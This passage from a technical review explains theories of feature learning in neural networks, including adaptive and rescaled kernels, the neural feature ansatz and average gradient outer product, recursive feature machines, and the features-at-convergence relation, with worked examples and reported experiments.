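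In a random network before training, each neuron in the second hidden layer has its own Gaussian weights, so its summed inputs on the $P$ training examples are $P$ jointly Gaussian numbers. Their covariance is, up to a constant, the activation kernel of the first layer. Two first layers with the same kernel therefore have the same effect on the second, even if their individual neurons are completely different. In a wide layer, the kernel barely fluctuates because it is an average over many neurons.

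Training on the labels makes some final-layer kernels more probable than others, and this in turn changes which kernels are probable in earlier layers. Each neuron contributes only a small part of its layer's kernel, so it responds to the average behaviour of the neighbouring layers rather than to individual neurons in them.

The resulting equations are simplest for one hidden layer of linear neurons. Let $K$ be the fixed kernel's matrix on the training inputs, $\hat K$ the adapted one, and $\delta=(y-\bar f)/T$ the vector of remaining training errors divided by the temperature. Then

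$$\hat K^{-1}=K^{-1}-\frac1N\Bigl[\delta\delta^{\top}-(\hat K+T I)^{-1}\Bigr],\qquad \bar f=\hat K(\hat K+T I)^{-1}y .$$

The prediction is kernel regression as before, with $\hat K$ in place of $K$. Subtracting $\delta\delta^\top$ from the inverse makes the kernel itself larger along $\delta$, so it grows in the direction of the errors that the network still makes. The other term in the bracket has little effect in mean-field scaling. If $\delta$ lies along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, that eigenvalue becomes

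$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{1-\chi},\qquad \chi=\frac{\lambda\,|\delta|^2}{N}.$$

Seroussi and colleagues call $\chi$ the feature learning scale. The squared length $|\delta|^2$ is a sum over $P$ examples, and the largest eigenvalues of a kernel matrix grow in proportion to $P$. For a given error per example, $\chi$ therefore grows roughly as $P^2/N$ and can be of order one even when $1/N$ is tiny. This difference between $\chi$ and $1/N$ is the separation of scales in the paper's title. The theory keeps the full dependence on $\chi$ and drops only corrections that are small because the network is wide.

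An expansion in powers of $1/N$ treats both as equally small and can fail badly. Seroussi and colleagues show this for a convolutional network with one hidden layer and 1,600 training examples. Computing $\chi$ from the errors of the infinitely wide network gives about 633 divided by the number of channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons). With 320 channels, $\chi$ would be about 2 and the adapted eigenvalue negative, which is impossible. In the full equations, the errors shrink as the kernel grows, which keeps $\chi$ below one. The resulting predictions were accurate at both 320 and 640 channels, even where the trained network's root-mean-square test error was about half that of the infinitely wide one.

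The theory also worked for networks with two hidden layers. Seroussi and colleagues trained 20 fully connected networks of this kind in mean-field scaling, on up to 1,024 examples labelled by a teacher with one neuron per layer. The predicted training error approached the measured error as the width increased. Compared with those of an infinitely wide network, the first-layer weights varied two to three times as much along the teacher's weight vector, but no more in other directions.

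In a convolutional network with 100 channels in each of its two hidden layers, the summed inputs to the second layer had a variance of 64.4 along the teacher's direction and about 2.3 along the directions of other random teachers. The distribution of these inputs was still almost perfectly Gaussian.

The theory relies on this Gaussian shape, which Seroussi and colleagues expect when a kernel has many large eigenvalues. They also examined a 256-channel version of Myrtle-5, a convolutional network, trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. Correlations between channels and between layers were mostly around 0.001. Most of the summed inputs were close to Gaussian, but those along the leading direction in the first two layers were not. The experiment supports the theory's assumptions on real images but does not test its error predictions.

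The Gaussian assumption fails for sparse parity because only a few neurons in Göring and colleagues' networks aligned with the target. A Gaussian population can have a larger variance on the relevant inputs, but it cannot split into a few specialised neurons and many idle ones.

### One number for the whole kernel

The simplest adaptation multiplies every entry of the kernel by the same factor. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, derived this factor by averaging over the weights one layer at a time, from output to input. For one hidden layer, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *From Kernels to Features*, obtained the same equations from the total size of the output weights.

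Suppose we hold the output weights $a_i$ of a linear network fixed and let the input weights vary according to their Gaussian prior. The output $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_i\,w_i\cdot x$ is then a sum of Gaussian variables, with covariance $qK$, where

$$q=\frac{1}{N\sigma_a^2}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i^2 .$$

The output weights affect the kernel only through this one number. Before training, $q$ has mean one and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$. The labels then make some values of $q$ more probable than others. Multiplying the prior for $q$ by the probability of the labels gives a posterior whose logarithm is, for large $N$ and up to a constant,

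$$\frac N2(\ln q-q)-\frac12\,y^{\top}(qK+TI)^{-1}y-\frac12\ln\det(qK+TI).$$

The part from the prior grows with $N$ and the part from the labels with $P$. In the proportional regime, where both go to infinity at a fixed ratio, the posterior becomes sharply peaked and $q$ takes the value at the peak. At zero temperature, and with fewer examples than input dimensions, setting the derivative to zero gives

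$$1-q=\frac PN\Bigl(1-\frac{\rho}{q}\Bigr),\qquad \rho=\frac1P\,y^{\top}K^{-1}y .$$

The number $\rho$ compares the labels with those expected under the fixed kernel $K$. If the labels came from a Gaussian process with covariance $K$, $\rho$ would average one and the kernel would not need to change. The factor $q$ stays close to one when $P$ is much smaller than $N$ and approaches $\rho$ when $P$ is much larger. At $P=N$ the solution is $q=\sqrt\rho$, so the kernel doubles when $\rho=4$. With $L$ hidden layers of equal width, the ratio $\rho/q$ becomes $\rho/q^L$, and $q^L$ multiplies the kernel.

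At zero temperature, this factor has no effect on the mean prediction, because it cancels between the kernel and its inverse. It does affect the variance of predictions across networks drawn from the posterior, which is proportional to $q$. The expected test error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus this variance. Narrow linear networks therefore do better than wide ones if $\rho$ is below one, and worse if it is above one. Li and Sompolinsky showed both cases in simulations. They also adapted the calculation to ReLU networks without a full derivation, and found that it predicted the networks' behaviour well at modest depth as long as the layers were not too narrow.

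For nonlinear neurons, the output at fixed output weights is no longer exactly Gaussian, but it can be approximated by a Gaussian with the same covariance. The same calculation then works with the nonlinear kernel. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) derives a closed formula for the test error of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer in the proportional regime, and describes deeper networks approximately, using a few order parameters. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents this approach as somewhat less rigorous than the infinite-width theory but more realistic, since layers in practice often have about as many neurons as there are training examples.

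Although a single factor is enough for the predictions, Li and Sompolinsky warn that no common factor can describe how the hidden kernels change, because learning changes different statistics of these kernels in different ways. In their theory, the average kernel of a hidden layer can develop blocks that reflect the structure of the task. When a network has $m$ outputs, an $m\times m$ matrix replaces the single factor used for the predictions.

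### Growth in some directions only

A small example shows how rescaling differs from directional growth. Take two training inputs with labels 2 and 0, a temperature of 0.5, and the kernel matrix

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The kernel's eigenvectors are $(1,1)$, which treats the inputs alike, and $(1,-1)$, which separates them, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The labels are the sum of these two vectors. Kernel regression multiplies each vector by $\lambda/(\lambda+T)$, which is 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the predictions are 1.25 and 0.25.

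Now let the kernel change in one of two ways, both of which triple the eigenvalue of $(1,-1)$ to 1.5:

| Kernel | Eigenvalue of $(1,1)$ | Eigenvalue of $(1,-1)$ | Predictions for labels 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 and 0.25 |
| All entries tripled | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 and 0.15 |
| Growth along $(1,-1)$ only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 and 0.00 |

Rescaling also strengthens the part that both inputs share, whereas directional growth does not change it. If the labels were 1 and −1, they would lie entirely along $(1,-1)$, and both changed kernels would predict 0.75 and −0.75. At zero temperature, all three kernels would reproduce any labels on these two inputs exactly. At that temperature, rescaling would not change the prediction on a new input, but directional growth could.

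The distinction between rescaling a kernel and changing it in specific directions matters most on tasks such as sparse parity. Multiplying a fixed kernel by a number does not enlarge the space its predictions lie in, so the same lower bound on the number of examples applies. A network that learns the task from far fewer examples than this bound must have changed its kernel in specific directions.

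### Why both theories can predict the same outputs

Despite this limitation, rescaling theories predict the outputs of many trained networks well, even in mean-field scaling, where the hidden layers change a lot. Rubin and colleagues explain why in the linear case.

We can see the reason from the equation for $\hat K$. In mean-field scaling, it reduces to $\hat K^{-1}=K^{-1}-\delta\delta^\top/N$. The regression formula implies that the mean output on the training inputs is the adapted kernel times the scaled errors, $\bar f=\hat K\delta$. Multiplying the equation for $\hat K^{-1}$ by $\bar f$ and rearranging gives

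$$\bar f=q\,K\delta,\qquad q=1+\frac{\delta\cdot\bar f}{N}.$$

This is exactly the equation for regression with the rescaled kernel $qK$. The kernel has grown only along the errors, but the mean output depends only on how the kernel acts on those same errors. Growth in that one direction therefore has the same effect as growth in all of them. In the example with labels 2 and 0, the tripled kernel leaves errors of 0.35 and −0.15. Growth of this form along those errors can give

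$$\hat K=\begin{pmatrix}2.64&0.65\\0.65&1.01\end{pmatrix},$$

which is not a multiple of $K$ but also predicts 1.65 and 0.15.

The two theories differ in how much variation they predict between the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior. Rubin and colleagues tested this on linear networks with 200 hidden neurons and 50 inputs, trained on 80 examples from a linear teacher. They compared the output variance along the teacher's outputs with the variance along those of a second teacher with perpendicular weights. Rescaling theory does not distinguish between the two. But in the trained networks, the variance along the true teacher's outputs grew relative to the other as the scaling moved towards mean-field, as the adaptive theory accurately predicted.

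That variance contains information about what the network has learned, but in a wide linear network it adds almost nothing to the test error, because output fluctuations shrink as $1/N$ in mean-field scaling. The mean output, which accounts for most of the error, is the same in both theories.

Labels can also reinforce structure already in the inputs. Suppose the input kernel is the identity plus a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of $yy^\top$, because inputs from the same class are slightly more alike. While the network has learned little, this similarity multiplies the extra term in the output covariance by $(1+\varepsilon P)^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $P=80$ examples, the factor is 25.

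In nonlinear networks, directional growth can also change the mean output. Rubin and colleagues added a small nonlinearity to both the teacher and the student. Their adaptive theory correctly predicted that the student would learn the nonlinear part of the target, while the fixed and rescaled kernels predicted that it would not. This is the clearest evidence in their work that directional growth improves predictions.

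The theories also agree for nonlinear networks, but only if one approximates the neurons by the covariance of their activations. They differ under a more detailed treatment of the nonlinearity. When a rescaled kernel fits a nonlinear network well, the task may not require the features that rescaling misses.

### Which approximation each scaling needs

Both theories start from the same posterior distribution of the outputs but use different order parameters. In rescaling theory, the order parameter is a single number, the total size of the output weights. The adaptive theory of Rubin and colleagues uses the average error on each of the $P$ training examples.

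In mean-field scaling, the exponent of the distribution grows in proportion to $N$, so a saddle-point approximation can replace the integral over all possible values with its largest contribution. In standard scaling, the output fluctuations do not shrink as the network widens. The approximation still works for the single number $q$, which is an average over all neurons, but the $P$ separate errors fluctuate too much for it. The adaptive theory therefore needs a correction, obtained by expanding the exponent to second order around the saddle point.

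Rubin and colleagues tested these theories on a linearly separable two-class task, using linear networks with 200 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 80 training examples. In mean-field scaling, the saddle-point theory matched the trained networks and the fixed kernel did not. In standard scaling, where feature learning is weak, all the theories were close to the experiments, but the saddle-point theory predicted a slightly too low test error. With a second-order correction, it agreed with both the experiments and Li and Sompolinsky's theory. The corrected theory also failed when fluctuations were even larger than in standard scaling.

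The corrected theory again reduces to rescaling when $N$ and $P$ grow together, but only for the mean output of linear networks, or of nonlinear networks under the covariance approximation. A good fit in standard scaling is therefore weak evidence for either theory, because the kernel changes too little to distinguish them.

### Kernels that vary more can adapt more

Before training, the factor $q$ differs slightly from one random network to the next. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) extends this observation to the entire kernel of a deep nonlinear network. This kernel varies between random networks of finite width, so the distribution of untrained networks is a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each possible kernel.

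Training changes the weights of this mixture. A kernel's weight after training is proportional to the probability it gives the observed labels, multiplied by the probability that a random network produces it. The logarithm of the first factor grows in proportion to $P$ and that of the second in proportion to $N$, so the kernels adapt whenever $P/N$ stays above zero as both grow.

For deep networks, Fischer and colleagues derive a pair of equations. One computes each layer's kernel from the layer before, as in a random network but with a correction. The other carries that correction backwards from the output, where it begins as

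$$\tilde C=\tfrac12\,(C+TI)^{-1}\bigl(yy^\top-C-TI\bigr)(C+TI)^{-1},$$

with $C$ the kernel of the outputs. The middle bracket compares the products of the labels with the kernel, so the correction pushes the kernel towards the labels. It decays exponentially from layer to layer on its way back, which leaves early layers with a weaker signal.

The range of available kernels depends on the size of the initial weights. Small weights make different inputs more alike as they pass through a deep random network, while large weights make similar inputs less alike. Kernels vary most between random networks near the critical point separating these two regimes, and Fischer and colleagues find that adaptation is strongest there. They also find a trade-off between closeness to this point and the scale of the network's output. Their theory explains why some initial weights allow a network to adapt more,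 but stronger adaptation improves predictions only if it favours directions that matter on new data.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) builds the kernels in the forward direction only. In this theory, each layer selects simple features of the previous layer whose squared activations correlate most strongly with the label, and constructs the next kernel from them.

### Predicting with the adapted kernel

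If a trained network acts like a kernel method, its final kernel and the training labels should determine its predictions on new inputs. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that this happens in two infinite-width limits with mean-field scaling.

With noisy training, the infinite-width limit is taken after the network reaches equilibrium. The relevant kernel, called the adaptive neural Bayesian kernel, is that of the last hidden layer's activations. For a network with one hidden layer and unit weight decay, the kernel matrix $\Phi$ minimises the sum of a data term and a penalty. The data term is $\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,y^\top(\Phi+TI)^{-1}y$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of feature learning, and it falls when the kernel grows in the directions of the labels $y$. The penalty is higher for kernels that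 random weights rarely produce, and computing it requires an inner maximisation. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, only the penalty remains, and the kernel keeps its initial value.

Without noise, they take the width to infinity first and then train for a long time with weight decay. The predictions now follow from the final neural tangent kernel. We can see why weight decay is necessary from a ReLU network with one hidden layer. When training stops, the pull of the remaining errors on each weight balances the decay:

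$$\sum_\mu\bigl[y_\mu-f(x_\mu)\bigr]\frac{\partial f(x_\mu)}{\partial\theta_\alpha}=\lambda\,\theta_\alpha .$$

Multiply both sides by $\partial f(x)/\partial\theta_\alpha$ and sum over all weights. The left side becomes a sum of tangent-kernel values. The right side becomes $2\lambda f(x)$, because doubling every weight of such a network quadruples its output. Hence

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_\mu \Theta(x,x_\mu)\bigl[y_\mu-f(x_\mu)\bigr],$$

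which is kernel regression with the final tangent kernel and a ridge of $2\lambda$. Without weight decay, the right side of the balance is zero and the argument gives no formula for $f$.

Lauditi and colleagues checked this on a network of width 5,000 that learned to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 from 300 images. Its predictions on test images agreed well with those of the final tangent kernel when they trained it with weight decay, but not without it. With noisy training, its predictions agreed with those of the adaptive Bayesian kernel. They also report lower test losses with their adaptive kernels than with fixed kernels on benchmark datasets.

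These results show that the final kernel is sufficient to compute the predictions. But a kernel measured in a trained network already reflects the features learned during training. Explaining how the kernel came about requires solving the equations for it, which have $P\times P$ unknowns per layer.

Lauditi and colleagues also criticise theories of the proportional regime for predicting the same mean output as lazy training, with changes only in the variance. They say this does not match their networks. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of limit. Li and Sompolinsky find that the mean is unchanged for linear networks at zero temperature, when $P$ grows along with $N$ in standard scaling. Lauditi and colleagues keep $P$ fixed, take $N$ to infinity in mean-field scaling, and study nonlinear networks. Their experiment shows that the unchanged mean does not extend to networks with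 strong feature learning, but it doesn't contradict Li and Sompolinsky's result in its original setting.

### Different neurons with the same kernel

A kernel does not determine how individual neurons encode the classes. Suppose a layer has four neurons, two of which respond with 1 to cats and 0 to dogs, while the other two do the opposite. The kernel is 0.5 for two images of the same animal and 0 for a cat and a dog. If instead all four neurons respond to cats with about 0.71, while two respond to dogs with about 0.71 and two with about −0.71, the kernel and the predictions of kernel regression stay the same, although each neuron now responds to both animals.

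A theory of these coding schemes has to keep some information about individual neurons. Alexander van Meegen and Haim Sompolinsky keep it by following output weights that align with the task. Rubin and colleagues explain that this approach gives the output weights an initial variance of order $1/N^3$, compared with $1/N^2$ in mean-field scaling. The weights then concentrate on definite values.

### Recurrent networks

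A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step of a sequence, so we can view it as a deep network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use this correspondence to describe both kinds of network with one set of kernel equations. The equations apply to noisy training in mean-field scaling.

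Their kernel compares different time steps as well as different inputs. A neuron's summed inputs at two steps can be correlated because the steps share weights. In an ordinary deep network, the weights of different layers are independent, so the equations are the same except that these correlations are set to zero. Bauer and colleagues tested the theory on recurrent networks that learned to produce one period of a cosine wave over ten steps. The measured kernels came closer to the predicted ones as the width increased.

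Bauer and colleagues then studied tasks where the network receives its input at the first step and a label only at the last. The outcome depends on the strength of the learning signal, which is, up to factors of the width, the squared label divided by the output variance that the initial weights would produce. Below a critical strength, recurrent and deep networks learn the same kernels, which already differ from those of lazy training. Above it, the recurrent network's activity at different steps becomes aligned, and one eigenvalue of its weight matrix separates from the rest. They observed both regimes in linear networks with 2,048 neurons trained on four perpendicular inputs.

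In such a task, the alignment between steps need not improve the predictions. The output depends on the kernel between different inputs at the last hidden step, and both kinds of network learned similar kernels there. Learning does not require the correlations between earlier and later steps, although they accompany it and greatly change the hidden representation.

The same correlations do affect performance when the task is to produce a sequence and some of its steps have no labels. The recurrent network can use these correlations to predict the unlabelled steps from the labelled ones. In a deep network with separate weights, the labelled steps provide almost no information about the unlabelled ones, so its predictions for those steps revert towards the mean.

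## Covariance of the weights and the average gradient outer product

A kernel matrix shows which training examples a layer treats as similar, but not which input directions make them similar. The weight covariance of the first layer shows these directions more directly. It is the $d\times d$ matrix $C=\frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}$, and for any unit vector $z$, $z^{\top}Cz$ is the mean squared projection of the neurons' weight vectors onto $z$.

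The covariance is simplest when the target depends on a single direction $u$, and the inputs and initial weights treat all directions alike. Rotating the inputs around $u$ then leaves the task unchanged, so in a wide network the covariance can contain only two different variances, $s_\parallel$ along $u$ and $s_\perp$ across it:

$$C=s_\parallel\,uu^{\top}+s_\perp\,(I-uu^{\top}).$$

Both equal $\sigma_w^2/d$ before training. Only the labels distinguish $u$ from other directions, so the difference $s_\parallel-s_\perp$ measures feature learning.

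For a linear network in mean-field scaling, we can compute the difference from the equation for the adapted kernel in the previous section, $\hat K^{-1}=K^{-1}-\delta\delta^{\top}/N$. Written for the weights, it becomes

$$C^{-1}=\frac{d}{\sigma_w^2}\,I-\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}\,vv^{\top},\qquad v=\sum_\mu\delta_\mu x_\mu .$$

The vector $v$ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its scaled error, and with many examples it points almost exactly along $u$. The variance across $u$ therefore stays at $\sigma_w^2/d$, while the variance along it grows to

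$$s_\parallel=\frac{s_\perp}{1-\chi},\qquad \chi=\frac{\sigma_a^2\,s_\perp\,|v|^2}{N}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the feature learning scale of Seroussi and colleagues, and $1/(1-\chi)$ equals $q$, the factor that multiplies the whole kernel in rescaling theory. If $q=2$, the weight variance doubles only along $u$, but the mean output is the same as if the whole kernel had doubled.

If the weights are Gaussian, their covariance determines the kernel. A Gaussian vector $w$ with covariance $C$ has the same distribution as $C^{1/2}g$, where the components of $g$ are independent with variance one, so $w\cdot x$ has the same distribution as $g\cdot(C^{1/2}x)$. The trained layer therefore acts like an untrained one with the stretched inputs $C^{1/2}x$. When $s_\parallel$ is four times $s_\perp$, the stretch along $u$ is twice the stretch across it. The experiment in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* used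 this kind of stretch to rescale the inputs, which gave a fixed kernel most of the advantage of feature learning.

If the weights are not Gaussian, two layers with the same covariance can compute different sets of functions. For example, a network with two inputs, the activation function $z^2/2$, and neurons with weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can compute only linear combinations of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. Neurons with weight vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ have the same covariance, but with output weights 1 and −1 they compute $x_1x_2$.

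### The neural feature ansatz

The covariance also ignores the output weights, so a neuron with no effect on the output counts as much as one that dominates it. The average gradient outer product avoids this problem because it depends only on the network's output:

$$G=\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\nabla f(x_\mu)\,\nabla f(x_\mu)^{\top}.$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. For a unit vector $z$, $z^{\top}Gz$ is the average squared slope of the output along $z$. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) notes that each diagonal entry of $G$ is the average squared derivative with respect to one input.

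Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the two matrices agree in trained networks. Let the rows of $W$ be the weight vectors of a layer's neurons, so that $W^{\top}W$ is $N$ times the covariance. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution) is that $W^{\top}W$ is proportional to $G$, with the gradients taken with respect to that layer's inputs. The version that appeared in *Science* in 2024 allows a power,

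$$W^{\top}W\;\propto\;G^{\alpha},$$

and proposes $\alpha=1/2$.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the original form on ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. They subtracted the initial weights before computing $W^{\top}W$, and its median correlation with $G$ was above 0.85. On four tasks that used photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97.

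Some of this agreement is automatic. A network depends on its inputs only through $Wx$, so we can write it as $f(x)=g(Wx)$, and the chain rule gives

$$G=W^{\top}\,\bigl\langle\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\bigr\rangle\,W .$$

The network therefore has zero slope along any direction in which all the neurons have zero weight. The ansatz also requires that the matrix in the middle not distort $W^{\top}W$ much. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs if the later layers are random and infinitely wide, using a common simplifying assumption about gradients and an average over the output weights. But their theorem holds for any first-layer weights, trained or not, so it can't explain how training determines them. They also prove that training itself makes the ansatz hold in a few special cases. For instance, with one training example $x$ and a first layer that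 starts at zero, every gradient step adds a multiple of $x$ to each weight vector, so $W^{\top}W$ and the average gradient outer product are both multiples of $xx^{\top}$.

Changing the inputs gives stronger evidence that these matrices identify the features a network uses. One of the face networks detected lipstick with about 91 per cent accuracy, but $G$ was largest around the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing the eye region that $G$ marked reduced accuracy by 27 points, to slightly above chance.

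In another experiment, they kept only the 2 per cent of pixels with the largest diagonal entries in $W^{\top}W$ and trained new networks on the reduced images. Selecting these pixels was enough to make the new networks consistently more accurate. However, the lipstick example shows that a network can select inputs that are merely correlated with the right answer.

### Recursive feature machines

Computing $G$ requires only a differentiable predictor, so a kernel method can use it too. The recursive feature machine does so through an adjustable matrix $M$ in its kernel:

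$$K_M(x,x')=\exp\Bigl(-\gamma\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}M\,(x-x')}\Bigr).$$

The algorithm starts with $M$ equal to the identity, fits the training data, computes $G$ for the fitted predictor, replaces $M$ with $G$, and repeats. $M$ stretches the inputs in the same way as a weight covariance. The algorithm has no hidden weights to train, so it doesn't use backpropagation, the usual method for computing the gradients of a deep network.

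Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, to which they had added a small corner star whose colour indicated the class. Training accuracy was 100 per cent from the first round, but test accuracy rose from 55.8 to 100 per cent over later rounds as $M$ concentrated on the star. The examples and the kernel formula stayed the same, so the change in $M$ caused the improvement. Ordinary networks showed a similar delayed rise on these images, which researchers call grokking when it comes after the training data are fitted.

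On the 121 tabular datasets, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.4 |
| Same kernel with $M$ fixed | 83.8 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.7 |
| Random forest | 82.0 |
| Neural network | 79.4 |

The learned matrix adds 1.6 points, mostly on the larger datasets. The rest of the 6-point lead over neural networks comes from kernel regression with this kernel, which involves no feature learning. Training on all the datasets took 40 minutes, compared with five hours for the neural networks.

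*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applied the recursive feature machine to modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 61. The method also showed grokking, which rules out explanations of grokking that depend on neurons or gradient descent on weights. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) uses the same matrix to explain why a deep network's representations of examples from the same class cluster together late in training. *K-Inverse-RFM* modifies the method for mathematical tasks with corrupted data, aiming to close a gap with neural networks.

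### The exponent depends on the network

A small example shows where the power in the ansatz comes from. Take a network with activation $z^2/2$, independent Gaussian inputs of variance one, and two perpendicular neurons, $w_1=(2,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$. Their squared lengths are 4 and 1, so

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training determines the output weights. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $|w_i|^2-2a_i^2$ stays constant for each neuron because the neuron's contribution to the output is quadratic in $w_i$ and linear in $a_i$. If all weights start close to zero, this constant is close to zero, so $a_i^2\approx|w_i|^2/2$. The squared output weights are therefore about 2 and ½.

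The gradient of the output is $\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot x)\,w_i$. The two summed inputs are independent with variances 4 and 1, so the cross terms average to zero. Each neuron contributes $a_i^2\,|w_i|^2\,w_iw_i^{\top}$, and

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2\cdot4\cdot4&0\\0&\tfrac12\cdot1\cdot1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}32&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $W^{\top}W$ have a ratio of 4, and those of $G$ have a ratio of 64. Since $4=64^{1/3}$, the exponent relating the two ratios is 1/3. In a two-layer linear network with balanced weights, the exponent is 1/2, so it depends on the activation function.

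*Emergence in non-neural models* uses the power 1/2 for networks with quadratic activations. The usual measure of agreement, cosine similarity, is 1 for exactly proportional matrices and would barely distinguish this power from other powers. In the example, the cosine similarity of $W^{\top}W$ is 0.993 with $G^{1/2}$ and 0.974 with $G$. High correlations in trained networks are therefore weak evidence for any particular power.

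Depth changes the exponent as well. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that it is $1/L$ for a linear network with $L$ layers of weights. The proof assumes gradient flow and balanced initial weights, meaning that $W_{l+1}^{\top}W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^{\top}$ for neighbouring layers. Gradient flow preserves this balance, and for two layers it gives

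$$G=W_1^{\top}W_2^{\top}W_2W_1=W_1^{\top}W_1W_1^{\top}W_1=(W_1^{\top}W_1)^2 .$$

Each further layer adds another factor of $W_1^{\top}W_1$. If the initial weights are not balanced, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the imbalance as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. In an experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between $W_1^{\top}W_1$ and $G^{1/5}$ was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 after it.

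For ReLU networks, sometimes no exponent works. Tansley and colleagues consider the target $[x_1]_++[x_2]_+$, where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ is the ReLU. Two neurons with weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ compute it exactly. Their $W^{\top}W$ is the identity, but for inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants,

$$G=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and no power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. If we add a third neuron with weight vector $(1,1)$ and output weight zero, $W^{\top}W$ becomes exactly $4G$. The ansatz now holds although the function has not changed, so it can depend on weights that do nothing.

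The subspace in which the weights concentrate is less sensitive to such details. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two to five layers on a target that depended on 5 of 20 input dimensions. At every depth, the first-layer weights concentrated in about five dimensions, more sharply with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

Even so, a predictor can be accurate when its $G$ is very different from the target's. Suppose the target is $x_2+\frac1n\cos(n^2x_1)$ and the network has learned only $x_2$. For $n=100$, the network's error never exceeds 0.01, but the average squared slope along $x_1$ is about 5,000 for the target and zero for the network. Conversely, adding a large constant to a perfect predictor makes its error large without changing $G$. So although *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* reports that a learned predictor's $G$ resembles the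 target's with surprisingly few examples, this resemblance does not guarantee a low error.

### A relation that holds at convergence

*Feature learning as alignment* (2024) describes the alignment between weights and gradients as a structural property of gradient descent. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, instead ask what must be true once training has stopped. Let $h_\mu$ be a layer's input on example $\mu$, and $\ell_\mu$ the loss on that example. When the weights no longer change, the pull of the average loss balances weight decay:

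$$\lambda W=-\frac1P\sum_{\mu}\frac{\partial\ell_\mu}{\partial(Wh_\mu)}\,h_\mu^{\top}.$$

Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ from the left and using the chain rule gives

$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{\lambda P}\sum_{\mu}\bigl(\nabla_{h}\ell_\mu\bigr)\,h_\mu^{\top}.$$

The right side combines each input with the direction in which changing that input would reduce the loss. Unlike the ansatz, this relation has no exponent to choose, and it holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that, at the end of training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the two sides of the relation were generally more strongly correlated than $W^{\top}W$ and $G$ were.

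They also constructed a task where the ansatz fails for every power. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and all but one in 100,000 inputs are exactly $(1,1,0,0)$. These inputs dominate $G$, and the output there changes only with $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $G$ lies mostly in those two directions. The weights must also fit the rare inputs, and the coefficient of $x_3x_4$ is 50 times that of $x_1x_2$. Weight decay keeps the weights as small as the fit allows, so $W^{\top}W$ lies mostly in the $x_3$ and $x_4$ directions. In a trained network with ten quadratic neurons, $W^{\top}W$ had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with $G$ and 0.994 with the matrix from the convergence relation. The example shows that the ansatz is not a general law, although few real datasets consist almost entirely of one repeated input.

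The convergence relation holds wherever training converges, so it does not distinguish a network that has memorised its examples from one that predicts well. It also requires weight decay, and its two sides correlate poorly for most of training before the correlation rises sharply near the end.

The recursive feature machine was about as accurate with the new matrix as with $G$. Over 120 tabular datasets, two variants averaged 85.2 and 85.0 per cent, against 85.1 per cent for the version with $G$ and 83.7 per cent for the kernel without feature learning. Boix-Adsera and colleagues offer an explanation for kernels that depend on inner products, where both updates sum the same products of training inputs and differ only in how they weight pairs of examples by similarity. On modular addition, the two weightings were almost proportional.

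On four-input parity with 50 inputs, both versions found the relevant inputs from 50,000 examples. With 25,000 examples, the version based on the convergence relation still learned the task, after a sudden transition. The dimension count for fixed kernels implies that, with 25,000 examples, such a kernel can capture at most 11 per cent of a four-input product, averaged over the 230,300 possible products. On parity, the method can become unstable if it continues after finding the solution, so one has to stop it early.

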